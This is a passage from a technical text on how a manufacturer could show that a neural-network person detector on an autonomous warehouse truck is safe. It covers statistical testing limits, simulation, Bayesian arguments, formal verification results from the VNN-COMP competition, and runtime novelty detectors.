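Finding and repairing faults does not get around the limit. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that reaching the aviation target would take 23 repairs, with the last fault taking 340,000 years to discover. Common faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. A team that retrains a detector on its misses should expect the remaining misses to become harder to find in much the same way.

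Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, and the observer had no prior opinion of it. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. By the same reasoning, 6,000 demands without a miss leave an even chance that the camera will miss someone in the next 6,000. A single truck faces that many demands in less than a year. The test therefore supports predictions over a period about as long as the test, but not over the life of a fleet.

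Both papers also examine redundancy, which the truck's manufacturer used to reduce the test from 6 million demands to 6,000. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so a program is more likely to fail on an input that another program has failed on.

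A camera and a laser scanner differ more than two programs do, but they can still fail together. If 1 demand in 100,000 makes both fail, the truck fails at twenty times the permitted rate, yet a test with 6,000 demands has only a 6% chance of including such a case. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes the related point that a monitor in a self-driving car does not make it easier to demonstrate safety statistically, because nobody can estimate the monitor's effectiveness separately from the car it supervises.

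The truck's manufacturer can avoid assuming independence by testing the camera on the demands that the scanner misses. If the scanner misses 1 demand in 1,000, and the camera misses at most 5 in 10,000 of those, the two rates can be multiplied whether or not the devices fail independently. This test also takes 6,000 demands, but they all have to be situations that the scanner misses, such as people leaning into the aisle above its beam, and the mix of situations has to be realistic.

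How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget, and neither 1993 paper sets a fixed limit for all systems. Readers often attribute a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands to the second paper, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

Aviation relies on a rigorous development process for software, while the British nuclear regulator also asks for statistical testing, according to Bishop and colleagues. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The aviation approach is weaker for a learned function, which has no specification to check against.

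### Counting pictures or encounters

The rule of three applies to independent demands, but camera frames from the same encounter are not independent. Suppose the engineers record 300 encounters with people, each lasting 100 frames, and the detector finds the person in all 30,000 frames. If every frame counts as a separate trial, the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, well within the camera's target. Counting each encounter as one trial only shows that the rate is below 1 in 100, a limit twenty times the target.

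The correct figure depends on the correlation *ρ* between the results for two frames of the same encounter. The recordings contain about as much information as 30,000/(1 + 99*ρ*) independent frames, which is about 600 if *ρ* is 0.5. Since the truck's target applies to whole demands, the manufacturer should count the 300 encounters.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much this matters for detectors that find cars in laser scans. They tested whether a limit on wrong detections still held after a change of distance, weather or dataset. They got a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases when they counted each frame as an independent trial, but in only 5 when they counted each recorded sequence as one trial.

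The study used the nuScenes dataset, which has 6,019 validation frames, but these come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Showing that an error rate is below 1% requires at least 299 independent sequences without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. Public datasets of this size would therefore be far too small for the truck's target even if they showed warehouses.

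Encounters within one warehouse are also related, because they share the same lamps, racks and floor. If one warehouse in ten has a feature that defeats the camera, a test in five warehouses has a 59% chance of including none with that feature. The manufacturer would need to test in 29 warehouses to have a 95% chance of including at least one, however many people walked past the truck in each.

Failures also tend to cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a system's inputs change gradually, so once they reach a region where the system fails, they tend to stay there. In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor has some doubt that the tests are independent, tests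 without failures at first raise confidence in the claim, but after a certain point more of them lower it.

A very long run without failures may mean that the system is good, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the checking procedure overlooks failures. If a system responds correctly to thousands of demands in tests with upright volunteers in a bright hall, an examiner would be right to ask about the tests before accepting the result.

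### Repeated tests, averages and changed conditions

Testing new versions until one passes favours a lucky result, even if every test uses new demands. Choosing among several networks by test score has the same effect. If a team tests 14 versions with 6,000 demands each, and every version's failure rate is exactly at the limit, the probability that at least one passes is 51%.

A standard correction is to divide the permitted 5% by the number of attempts, as Patel and Jung advise for safety arguments that rely on several results at once. If the manufacturer expects up to ten attempts, each test needs about 10,600 demands instead of 6,000.

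A manufacturer that chooses a detector by its average over all people can also end up with the one that misses more of the people nearby. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) compares two networks on street scenes. The second had a slightly better standard averaged miss rate, at 11.0% against 11.6%, but it was worse for pedestrians in the foreground, at 5.2% against 4.5%. The paper treats these pedestrians as critical for safety. The rates are for single pictures, so they are not comparable with the truck's target per demand.

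Changed conditions can also have a large effect. Patel and Jung set a threshold in clear weather at which about 9% of the accepted detections in a frame were wrong. At the same threshold in rain, 17% were wrong. A common summary measure of how well the detector separates correct from wrong detections did not fall, so it did not reveal the problem. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, and the comparison counted frames as independent, so rain may not explain the whole increase. Still, Patel and Jung are right to accept a result as evidence for another condition only after testing in that condition. If the truck's manufacturer wants to show that the camera meets its limit in each of ten conditions, it needs ten tests of 6,000 demands each, which would take about 2,000 hours in total to stage.

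A detector can also meet one limit by performing worse against another. In the same study, the transferred thresholds that met a limit of 1% kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The truck has an equivalent trade-off between misses and false stops, so the manufacturer should report both from the same test at the same settings.

### Simulation

A simulator can run demands day and night on many computers without endangering anyone, so testing 6 million of them is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had eased the limit on testing, but added that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment works properly and whether the procedure for judging each answer is right. For a camera, the simulated pictures are also in doubt, because they may not reproduce dust on the lens or glare from shrink-wrap.

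The manufacturer can check the simulator by recreating real demands in it and comparing the results. Suppose the detector's output is the same in reality and simulation for 1,000 pairs of demands. By the rule of three, the outputs could still differ in up to 0.3% of demands, which is six times the camera's permitted miss rate. Agreement on ordinary demands is also weak evidence about the rare ones that the detector misses, and a good detector produces few real misses to compare.

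Even slight doubt about the simulator can raise the estimated failure rate well above what the simulation suggests. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% sure of a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ but thinks it might otherwise be 10⁻². The overall probability is then about 10⁻³, nearly all of it due to the 10% chance of the higher value. For the truck, suppose 6 million simulated demands support the full target, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator is misleading and the truck actually fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 100,000, or 21 times the target.

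Simulation is more convincing for finding misses than for counting them. If the simulated truck fails to brake for someone carrying a mirror, engineers can test the same situation with a real truck.

### Deliberately difficult cases

To find weaknesses, engineers can also concentrate on demands that they expect to cause failures. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) ranks pictures of road traffic by risk before testing a pedestrian detector on them. Its discovery rate for critical failures was 34.0% with random selection and 98.5% with the riskiest pictures.

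However, the miss rate on difficult cases is not the miss rate in use, and a clean result on them may reduce the number of other tests only slightly. Suppose 2% of the truck's demands are difficult and the detector never fails on those. The other 98% must still have a miss rate below about 5.1 in 10,000, and showing this takes some 5,900 ordinary demands instead of 6,000. The manufacturer can skip these tests only with a good argument that ordinary demands are easier for the network. They plausibly are, but networks sometimes fail on pictures that look easy to people.

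Importance sampling uses difficult cases more systematically. Engineers test rare situations more often than they occur in practice and give each result a correspondingly smaller weight. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such methods typically need detailed data or a validated model of the environment. They also cite a call for a firmer statistical basis for scenario testing, including rules for when to stop testing and for claims about how realistic a simulation is. The truck's manufacturer may know the weights only roughly.

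### Evidence from before the test

The rule of three does not use anything the manufacturer knew before testing. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge in a prior, which states how probable each possible miss rate is, and then update the prior with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when there are few or no misses, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only a probability *θ* that the miss rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *ε*. The method then uses the least favourable prior that is consistent with this statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the formula. After *n* demands without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is below *p* is at least:

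*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In this worst case, the detector either only just meets the goal or is only just too bad to accept. For self-driving cars, the paper finds that an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

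For the truck's camera, let the goal be 5 misses in 100,000 demands, ten times better than the limit:

| Prior confidence that the camera meets the goal | Demands without a miss needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1,700 |
| 50% | 6,500 |
| 10% | 11,400 |

The saving therefore depends on justifying the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple estimate for this kind of evidence. If a development process has succeeded in all of *k* earlier projects, and the observer started without an opinion, the expected probability of success in the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successful projects, and showing that just one earlier detector met the goal would have taken 60,000 demands without a failure. A manufacturer without earlier projects starts at 50% and needs slightly more demands than under the rule of three.

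A single miss during testing can cancel the advantage of prior confidence. Suppose the assessor also believes that no camera can do better than one miss in a million demands. In the worst case, a camera that meets the goal would be extremely unlikely to miss, so a miss is strong evidence that it does not meet the goal. At 90% prior confidence, one miss raises the number of test demands required from 1,700 to about 14,000, compared with 9,500 by the ordinary method.

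Salako and Muhammad show that the level of detail in the records also affects how much confidence an assessor can claim. Their classifier can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. If the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred but can set a lower bound only on the total failure rate, one failure reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. If the assessor knows only that a failure occurred, confidence recovers with later success, so the less detailed record supports a more optimistic claim. The truck's manufacturer should log misses and false stops separately and justify a lower bound on the rate of each.

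### Releasing in stages

A manufacturer could also start with a few trucks and add more as they operate without accidents. Bishop and colleagues provide a mathematical basis for this practice. They calculate how much longer the fleet can run before the probability of an accident exceeds an accepted limit, rather than trying to prove a failure rate for its whole life. They call this remaining operating time the confidence horizon. It grows as the trucks operate safely, but a larger fleet uses it up sooner.

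Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough estimate of 5% for the probability of a failure within the next 5,300 or so demands, after 100,000 demands without a failure to brake. Ten trucks would take about 260 hours to encounter those 5,300 demands, and fifty trucks about 53 hours.

Bishop and colleagues consider machines such as self-moving factory cranes the easier cases, because there are few of them and they do limited work in protected surroundings. The warehouse truck is closer to these machines than to a car on public roads, although it shares its aisles with pedestrians.

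The main objection is that people at the first sites bear the risk while the manufacturer gathers the evidence. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) openly accepts a significant chance that the risk at release is higher than intended, provided feedback reduces the uncertainty quickly. That is hard to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation, under which the truck must meet the safety requirements when it goes on sale or into service.

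A pilot that does not rely on the camera avoids most of this conflict. The manufacturer can fit twenty trucks with extra conventional scanners, limit their speed so that they are safe without the camera, and record what the camera network would have done. At two demands an hour each, the trucks collect 6,000 real demands in 150 hours. To find out when the network missed a person, the manufacturer can check the scanners' logs, which show most of these cases. It also needs overhead cameras in at least some of the aisles to find cases in which the scanners missed the person too.

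## Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has recorded. Unlike a test, which shows only how the network behaves on the pictures in that test, a proof needs no sampling, so the number of test demands doesn't matter. Its value for the truck depends on whether the manufacturer can describe a set of pictures worth covering.

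### Local robustness

Let *f* be the network, *X* the set of inputs and *ψ* the requirement on the output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether

*ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for all *x* in *X*.

A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, engineers can run that input through the network to confirm the failure. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the requirement. Often it runs out of time before doing either, and the requirement is neither proved nor disproved.

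Researchers have mostly studied a property called local robustness. Take a picture *x*₀ that the network classifies correctly, and let every brightness value in it change by at most a small amount *ε*. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if it gives the correct answer for every picture that can result. The truck brakes when the network's score exceeds a threshold *t*, so for a picture of a person the condition is:

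*f*(*x*) > *t* for all *x* with |*xᵢ* − *x*₀,*ᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

Here *i* indexes the brightness values, of which a colour picture of 640 × 480 pixels has 921,600. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the set contains about 3⁹²¹⁶⁰⁰ pictures, a number with some 440,000 digits. A proof can cover all of these pictures, although there are far too many to test individually.

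### A network small enough to check by hand

This network has one input *x*, two neurons and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)
*h*₂ = max(0, 1 − 2*x*)
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, a very common operation called ReLU. Suppose *y* must not exceed 0.3 for any *x* between 0.4 and 0.6.

Bound propagation carries the input range through the network one step at a time. Over this range, 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of *h*₂. Adding the two upper limits gives *y* ≤ 0.4, which is too weak to prove the requirement.

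The true maximum is 0.2. Each neuron reaches 0.2 only where the other is zero, the first at *x* = 0.6 and the second at *x* = 0.4. Adding the limits ignores that both neurons depend on the same *x*. A bound calculated this way can be too high but never too low, so a failed proof doesn't mean that the requirement is false.

Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. Between 0.4 and 0.5, *h*₁ is always zero and *h*₂ is at most 0.2, so *y* ≤ 0.2. Between 0.5 and 0.6, *h*₂ is always zero and *h*₁ is at most 0.2, so again *y* ≤ 0.2. The requirement therefore holds across the whole range. Engineers call this method branch and bound. The tool computes a bound, splits the problem wherever the bound is too weak to prove the requirement, and continues until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample.

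The best tools also use tighter bounds. When *z* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 0.2)/2. This gives *h*₁ ≤ *x* − 0.4 and *h*₂ ≤ 0.6 − *x*. The *x* cancels in the sum, which leaves *y* ≤ 0.2 without any splitting. In larger networks such lines usually leave a gap too, and it tends to widen from layer to layer.

Computing the bounds once is fairly quick, but the splitting can take very long. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for the 921,600 brightness values of a picture would give far too many to check. For pictures, tools therefore usually split on neurons, treating the case where a neuron's value is positive separately from the case where it is cut to zero. Thirty undecided neurons give up to about a billion cases, and each further neuron doubles the number. The problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and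 colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Tight bounds help because they often settle many cases at once.

### The verification competition of 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared tools on common tasks every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 24 groups of tasks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). There were 3,373 tasks on 467 networks, and most tasks had time limits between 20 seconds and about 20 minutes.

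The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The winner's share is slightly inflated because 1,080 of the tasks concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Without those tasks, it is 91%.

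The table gives the winner's results for a selection of tasks. Some time limits are averages.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying small pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
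| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detection (reduced YOLOv2) | not comparable | 8,112 | 5 min | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifying large pictures (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tasks let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Several groups also leave out tasks that a simple method can solve, so the shares do not indicate how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary picture.

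The object detection task is closest to the truck's. The network must keep at least one sufficiently confident box around the same object when the picture changes slightly. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but the pictures measure only 52 × 52 pixels, and the researchers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The truck's 640 × 480 camera produces more than a hundred times as many values per picture.

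### Errors in the tools

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, in a group of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Engineers can easily detect a false counterexample by running it through the network, but a false proof is much harder to notice and could leave a dangerous network in service.

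On the vision transformer tasks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The proposers had removed most transformer tasks with counterexamples and warned that the remaining tasks might not expose false proofs. A manufacturer should therefore check an important result with a second, independently written tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

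Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that answers very close to a limit can change with the details of the calculation. For the truck, it would be prudent to prove that the score stays above the braking threshold by some margin, and to do the proof on the network exactly as it runs on the truck's computer.

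### Small controllers

Proofs already work well for controllers with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft, and each has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the encounter. When researchers first verified these networks, checking one property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The best tools now prove or disprove the requirement in all 186 benchmark tasks, often in about two seconds each. The networks fail a quarter of these requirements. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how engineers can run such checks in commercial software, which has supported them since release R2026a.

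Tools can also prove properties of a controller together with the machine it controls. Sasaki and colleagues describe a small network that controls a car's speed. When the car ahead suddenly slows down, the network must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. For a range of starting positions and speeds, a tool computes every state the two cars could reach, taking into account the network's response every tenth of a second. One such tool, CORA, completed the proof in about three seconds.

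The same tool found violations in several other systems, including a simple model of an aircraft. It reached no answer for a docking spacecraft. Simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of possible states grew too large to be useful.

On the truck, a suitable candidate would be a small network that sets the braking force from the distance to an obstacle, the speed and the weight of the load. The manufacturer could prove that the network always commands full braking when gentler braking would not stop the truck in the remaining distance. But an ordinary formula might work just as well and would be easier to check.

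### Pictures of people

A manufacturer could prove local robustness for all 6,000 recordings of people in a test set and still know little about how the network will respond to the next visitor. A different jacket changes thousands of brightness values by far more than one step, so the visitor's picture will lie outside every set that the proofs cover. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) also notes how small these sets are. Increasing *ε* does not solve this. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) observe in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set large enough to reach from a daytime picture to a night-time one also contains pictures that no camera could take.

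The manufacturer wants to prove that the truck brakes for every picture of a person in its path. A verification tool would need a mathematical definition of all such pictures, which nobody has. *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes most such properties as impossible to specify in a form that the tools can analyse. According to *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), describing the right inputs by hand is no easier than programming the task directly. The manufacturer chose a learned function because nobody could program the task directly.

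This objection is correct, and faster computers will not remove it. It leaves room for proofs of narrower properties, and researchers have tried several.

### Proofs over position and light

Engineers can vary something physical, such as the position of the camera, instead of letting every pixel vary freely. One group of tasks in the 2026 competition did this for networks that recognise objects indoors, and the winner solved 99 of 100. However, the movements were extremely small, such as 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees. At its top speed, the truck travels 0.01 mm in about seven millionths of a second.

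Ghalan and colleagues studied light and weather. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car and took pictures from the same places on the road in clear conditions, in fog, at night and in low sun. For each place, they defined a whole range of pictures with a single number *s* between 0 and 1:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s* × (*x*_fog − *x*_clear)

The tool then handles one unknown instead of thousands. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces, bounded the steering error in each, and averaged the errors along the road. A calculation for 133 places took a few minutes.

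Between the recorded conditions, the method found steering shifts above the tolerated amount that checking only the recorded pictures would have missed. On one road, full fog shifted the average steering of a network trained only in clear weather by 0.69 times the tolerated amount, but fog at a strength of 0.41 shifted it by 1.01 times that amount. Low sun shifted it by 0.37 times the tolerated amount at full strength and by 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60.

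Ghalan and colleagues use these excesses to explain why the car left its lane on every test drive in these conditions. But the excesses occurred at partial strength, so they cannot explain drives that took place at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. The averaged error may be a poor measure of safety, since averaging can hide a large error in one bend. Nobody has driven the car at partial strength, and it is uncertain whether a blend of a clear picture and a night picture resembles real dusk.

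The truck's manufacturer could still use the idea to fill gaps in its lighting tests. Engineers would park the truck in front of a mannequin, take one picture in bright light and one in dim light, and try to prove that the detector finds the mannequin in every blend of the two pictures. The proof would hold only for that mannequin in that posture and position, so a crouching person two metres further away would need a separate proof.

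*Generate and Verify* proposes a related approach, in which a second network generates pictures from a few meaningful quantities so that a tool can check the detector over ranges of those quantities. The competition had 21 tasks of this type, in which one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The winner solved 20, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers only pictures that the generating network can produce, so if it never produces a person carrying a large box, the proof doesn't apply to people carrying large boxes.

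### Using a second network as the definition

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests replacing the missing definition with another trained network. In its example, one network drives a car and a second, trained on different data, recognises stop signs. A tool can then try to prove that the car slows down whenever the second network detects a stop sign. The paper suggests that notified bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply these specification networks.

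For the truck, this would prove that the detector reports everyone the specification network reports. The proof would not cover people whom both networks miss, who are probably the hardest to see. Someone would also have to measure the specification network's own miss rate by testing. The proposal is more useful for finding disagreements between two networks than for showing that either is right.

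### Certified training

Engineers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. During training, the program penalises the network for weak bounds as well as for wrong answers. This can make proofs much easier for small controllers. Sasaki and colleagues compare two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the network with ordinary training and about 2 seconds to verify the one whose training accounted for whole sets of inputs.

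With pictures, the cost in accuracy is high. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes:

| Permitted change in brightness | Correct answers | Correct answers with a proof of local robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these pictures correctly. Telling a person from an empty aisle is easier than choosing among ten classes, so the truck's detector would probably lose less accuracy. But even a small loss could raise the number of misses to many times the camera's allowance of 5 in 10,000 demands. A detector that is provably stable but misses more people would make the truck more dangerous.

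### Proofs about the rest of the truck

The most practical option is to replace the network in the proof with an assumption about its output. The manufacturer could try to prove that if the detector reports a person beyond the truck's stopping distance of about 1.9 metres, the control system stops the truck in time at every speed and load within the operating limits. This requirement is easy to state because its quantities are distances, speeds and weights, and the tools can handle problems of this size.

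Such a proof could uncover a mistake that staged tests might miss, such as a braking command that arrives too late at one combination of speed and load. It would depend on an accurate model of the brakes and the floor, and it would not cover a broken cable or a worn brake pad. The assumption about the detector also remains unproved, so the manufacturer still has to run the camera's 6,000 test demands.

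## Preparing for unforeseen inputs

The truck's 6,000 test demands, and any proofs about its controller, cover only situations somebody thought of. Over years of use, its cameras will also record scenes unlike anything in the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer can't list these scenes in advance, but it can assess whether the truck would detect that something is wrong, what it would do next, and whether it would act in time.

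The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires this kind of reaction. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A camera network that no longer recognises people isn't fully effective, so another part of the truck has to detect the failure and apply the brakes.

### Four kinds of unforeseen input

| Kind | Example in the warehouse | What could reveal it |
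|---|---|---|
| Rare input inside the operating limits | A visitor in a mascot costume | Difference from the training data, or the laser scanner |
| Input outside the limits | Smoke, or an aisle darker than 50 lux | A smoke or light sensor |
| Sensor degradation | Dust, condensation, a camera knocked out of line | Comparison with a known object or another camera |
| Deliberate manipulation | A printed pattern on a jacket, a laser pointer aimed at the lens | The laser scanner, or a sudden change in the picture |

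The truck has to brake for the visitor in the costume, because the operating limits include anyone on the warehouse floor. In smoke it only has to recognise that it can't work safely, and then stop working. A simple rule can often do this, since many limits concern things an ordinary sensor measures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can verify and certify such rule-based monitors.

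Degradation is harder to detect when it is slow. If dust dims the picture a little every day, a program that compares today's picture with yesterday's will never raise an alarm. It needs a fixed reference, such as a picture from the day of delivery.

Failure rates are of little use for assessing manipulation, because someone who wants to fool the camera will search for a pattern that works, however rarely it would turn up by chance. Perlo and colleagues list feeding false signals to sensors as one way people could make robots cause harm. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate. Section 1.1.9 requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against corruption. That covers someone who replaces the trained model, but probably not someone who wears a jacket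 patterned to fool the model, because the camera records the jacket correctly.

### How a detector of unusual inputs works

A novelty detector is a program that scores how unfamiliar each picture is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually call this task out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews a large number of methods, many of which rely on the network's confidence, distance from the training data or disagreement between models.

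Confidence is the cheapest signal because the network already computes it. Suppose that the truck's network gives each picture a raw score *a* for "empty aisle" and *b* for "person", and converts them into a confidence that the aisle is empty:

confidence = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

An ordinary empty aisle might score *a* = 7 and *b* = 2, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. A strange picture that matches neither class might score *a* = −3 and *b* = −8 and get the same confidence, because only the difference between the scores counts. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a widely used confidence measure generally depends only on differences between scores. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also warns that a model can give wrong answers with high confidence. Using the raw scores instead would expose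 this strange picture, but those scores work badly in other cases.

Distance methods use features, the values that the network computes on the way to its answer. If a feature averages 10 on the training pictures with a standard deviation of 2, a picture with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and looks suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features and allows for correlations between them. These methods fail when an unusual object has ordinary features. For example, a person crouching under a grey tarpaulin may have much the same texture and outline as a covered pallet.

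In the disagreement method, engineers train several networks and set an alarm to go off when their answers differ. This multiplies the computing work, and networks trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake. Hodge and colleagues consider the usual versions inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation, though they may be suitable for checks before release.

Dario and colleagues also tried a much simpler program that measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy, and raises an alarm if any value is extreme compared with the training pictures. It doesn't recognise objects, but it works independently of the network.

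### What recent experiments found

Researchers usually set the threshold so that 5% of familiar pictures cause a false alarm, then measure the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector flags. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* for 21 novelty detectors attached to a strong image classifier. The familiar pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the result of the best detector for each set of unfamiliar pictures.

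| Unfamiliar pictures | Number | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 10,000 | 98.8% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 78.8% |
| Species | 10,000 | 59.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 35.0% |

The last set contains photographs that ImageNet had mislabelled and that belong in none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Such pictures are hard because they resemble something familiar. The warehouse equivalent is a person who looks like part of a pallet load, which is also the most dangerous case for the truck. With 655 pictures, sampling error is below 4 percentage points, so it can't explain the gap.

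Models that match pictures with text did somewhat better, but none flagged more than 49% of this set. When the researchers gave one of them the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it flagged 94%. So the model could distinguish the objects once it had their names, but a manufacturer has no such list for unforeseen inputs.

The table also overstates likely performance, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results. A manufacturer has to choose beforehand, and published rankings are a poor guide. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 collections of pictures, and every detector let through more than 80% of the unfamiliar pictures in at least one collection. In *SABRE* (2026), a detector that scored 97.7 on natural photographs scored 31.2 on medical images of tissue, where guessing would score 50. It rated ordinary tissue as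 stranger than the real outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 models and finds that a method that works well on one type of shift may be unreliable on another. De la Jara and colleagues advise developers to report the worst result rather than the average, and to test again whenever the model or its surroundings change. For the truck, this means testing the novelty detector in warehouses, with the network the truck will use.

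An experiment by Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026) is closer to the truck's problem. They trained a monitor to predict when a common object detector misses a person. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of a second, general-purpose network and rejects the picture if they don't match. The researchers tested it on 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO collection and on six sets of unusual pictures, keeping the same rejection threshold for the unusual ones.

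| Share of people detected | No monitor | Standard novelty detectors | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.3% | 65.1–65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 67.3–68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of all six unusual sets | 29.1% | 29.8–32.8% | 34.2% |

These percentages count only the people in pictures that the monitor accepted. Standard novelty detectors hardly helped on everyday photographs, because the pictures in which the object detector missed someone weren't particularly unusual. The trained monitor helped a lot on those photographs but much less on the unusual sets, most of which are drawings, paintings and other depictions that a warehouse truck will rarely encounter. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both kinds of picture, which contradicts its results.

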